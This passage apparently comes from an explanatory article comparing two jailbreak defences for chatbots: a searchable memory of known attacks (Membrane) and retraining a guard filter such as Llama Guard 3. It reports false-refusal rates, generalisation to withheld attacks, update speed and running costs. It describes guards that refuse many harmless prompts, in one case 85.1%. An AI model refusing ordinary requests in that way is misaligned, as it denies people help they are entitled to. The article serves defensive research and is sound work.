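With Qwen3-8B, putting the examples in the memory reduced false refusals, while training the guard on the same examples made it refuse more of everything. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' worry that fine-tuning damages a model's existing abilities, although here it damaged a guard's judgement rather than a chatbot's general abilities.

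Membrane compares much less favourably with Llama Guard 3. After training for known attacks, Llama Guard 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Membrane on both test sets and blocked more harmful ones. It was already a specialised filter, so training had a better starting point. The version trained with an attack withheld lost its advantage over Membrane and refused 85.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard.

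These figures don't measure which method stops more jailbreaks, because none of the prompts were disguised. They also don't show the best results training can achieve. After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold so that the system refused as many harmless training prompts as before. The same step might have reduced these refusals while letting more harmful requests through.

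Peng and colleagues may have underestimated how often fine-tuning causes false refusals, because they trained the guard on harmless prompts from WildChat and measured false refusals on the same collection. They acknowledge that part of the improvement probably came from the guard getting used to WildChat. A fair comparison would give both methods the same attacks and harmless prompts, set both to the same false refusal rate, and test them on withheld attacks and unfamiliar harmless requests.

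### When each option wins

Updating the memory is faster than retraining. A developer can add a confirmed attack and its refusal within minutes, and the entry works on the next request. But this advantage is smaller than it seems if training a filter takes only hours, because either way someone has to notice the attack first and the update has to be tested before release. Peng and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, which could save more time than a faster update would.

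Access to the model's weights matters less than many papers on memories imply. A developer who can reach a chatbot only through an API can't retrain it, but can still train a separate filter. Peng and colleagues protected GPT-4o this way. A memory has an advantage over retraining when the guard is itself available only through an API. Even then, some designs need more than text from the API. Choi and colleagues did not test Membrane with GPT-5-Mini or Gemini 3 Flash because those APIs don't provide some of the outputs its components use.

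A memory is easier to correct than a retrained filter. One of the variants that Peng and colleagues generated was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. If that prompt entered a memory as an attack, a developer could find it and delete it. A developer can also remove a LoRA correction, but that removes everything the filter learned in the update. To remove the effect of one bad example, the developer has to train again without it.

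Running costs tend to favour retraining. A memory adds a search and a longer prompt to every request, while a fine-tuned guard costs the same to run as it did before. In Membrane, the relevance check accounts for 64% of the text that the language model reads and 84% of what it writes. Let *c* be the extra computing time per request, *N* the number of requests between updates, and *C* the time needed to retrain. On computing time alone, the memory is cheaper when:

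*cN* < *C*

If, for illustration, the memory adds 2 seconds per request and retraining takes 10 hours, the memory's total added time equals the retraining time after 36,000/2 = 18,000 requests. A service with 100,000 requests a day would reach that number in a little over four hours. A company with 300 requests a day would take 60 days, so the memory would use less time than retraining if the company would otherwise retrain more often than every 60 days. A server that handles many requests at once would need less time for each.

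The evidence for broad protection is strongest for fine-tuning with many generated variants, which produced the 93.6% cut for altered attacks. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned guard also transferred well to attacks outside its training data. A memory can match this only if its entries describe the attack strategy and the search finds them. Broad protection is less useful if the guard also learns to refuse harmless requests, as Choi and colleagues' version for a withheld attack did.

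A developer can use both the memory and retraining. The memory could block a new attack on the first day and collect confirmed examples and harmless look-alikes for retraining the filter later. Once the retrained filter stops the attack with the entry switched off and passes the same tests on harmless requests, the developer could archive the entry to keep the memory small.

No major AI developer appears to have reported using a memory of this kind in production. KakaoBank, a South Korean online bank, funded the research on Membrane and employs several of its authors, but the paper reports experiments, not a service in use. Anthropic trained a new filter to fix the jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline.
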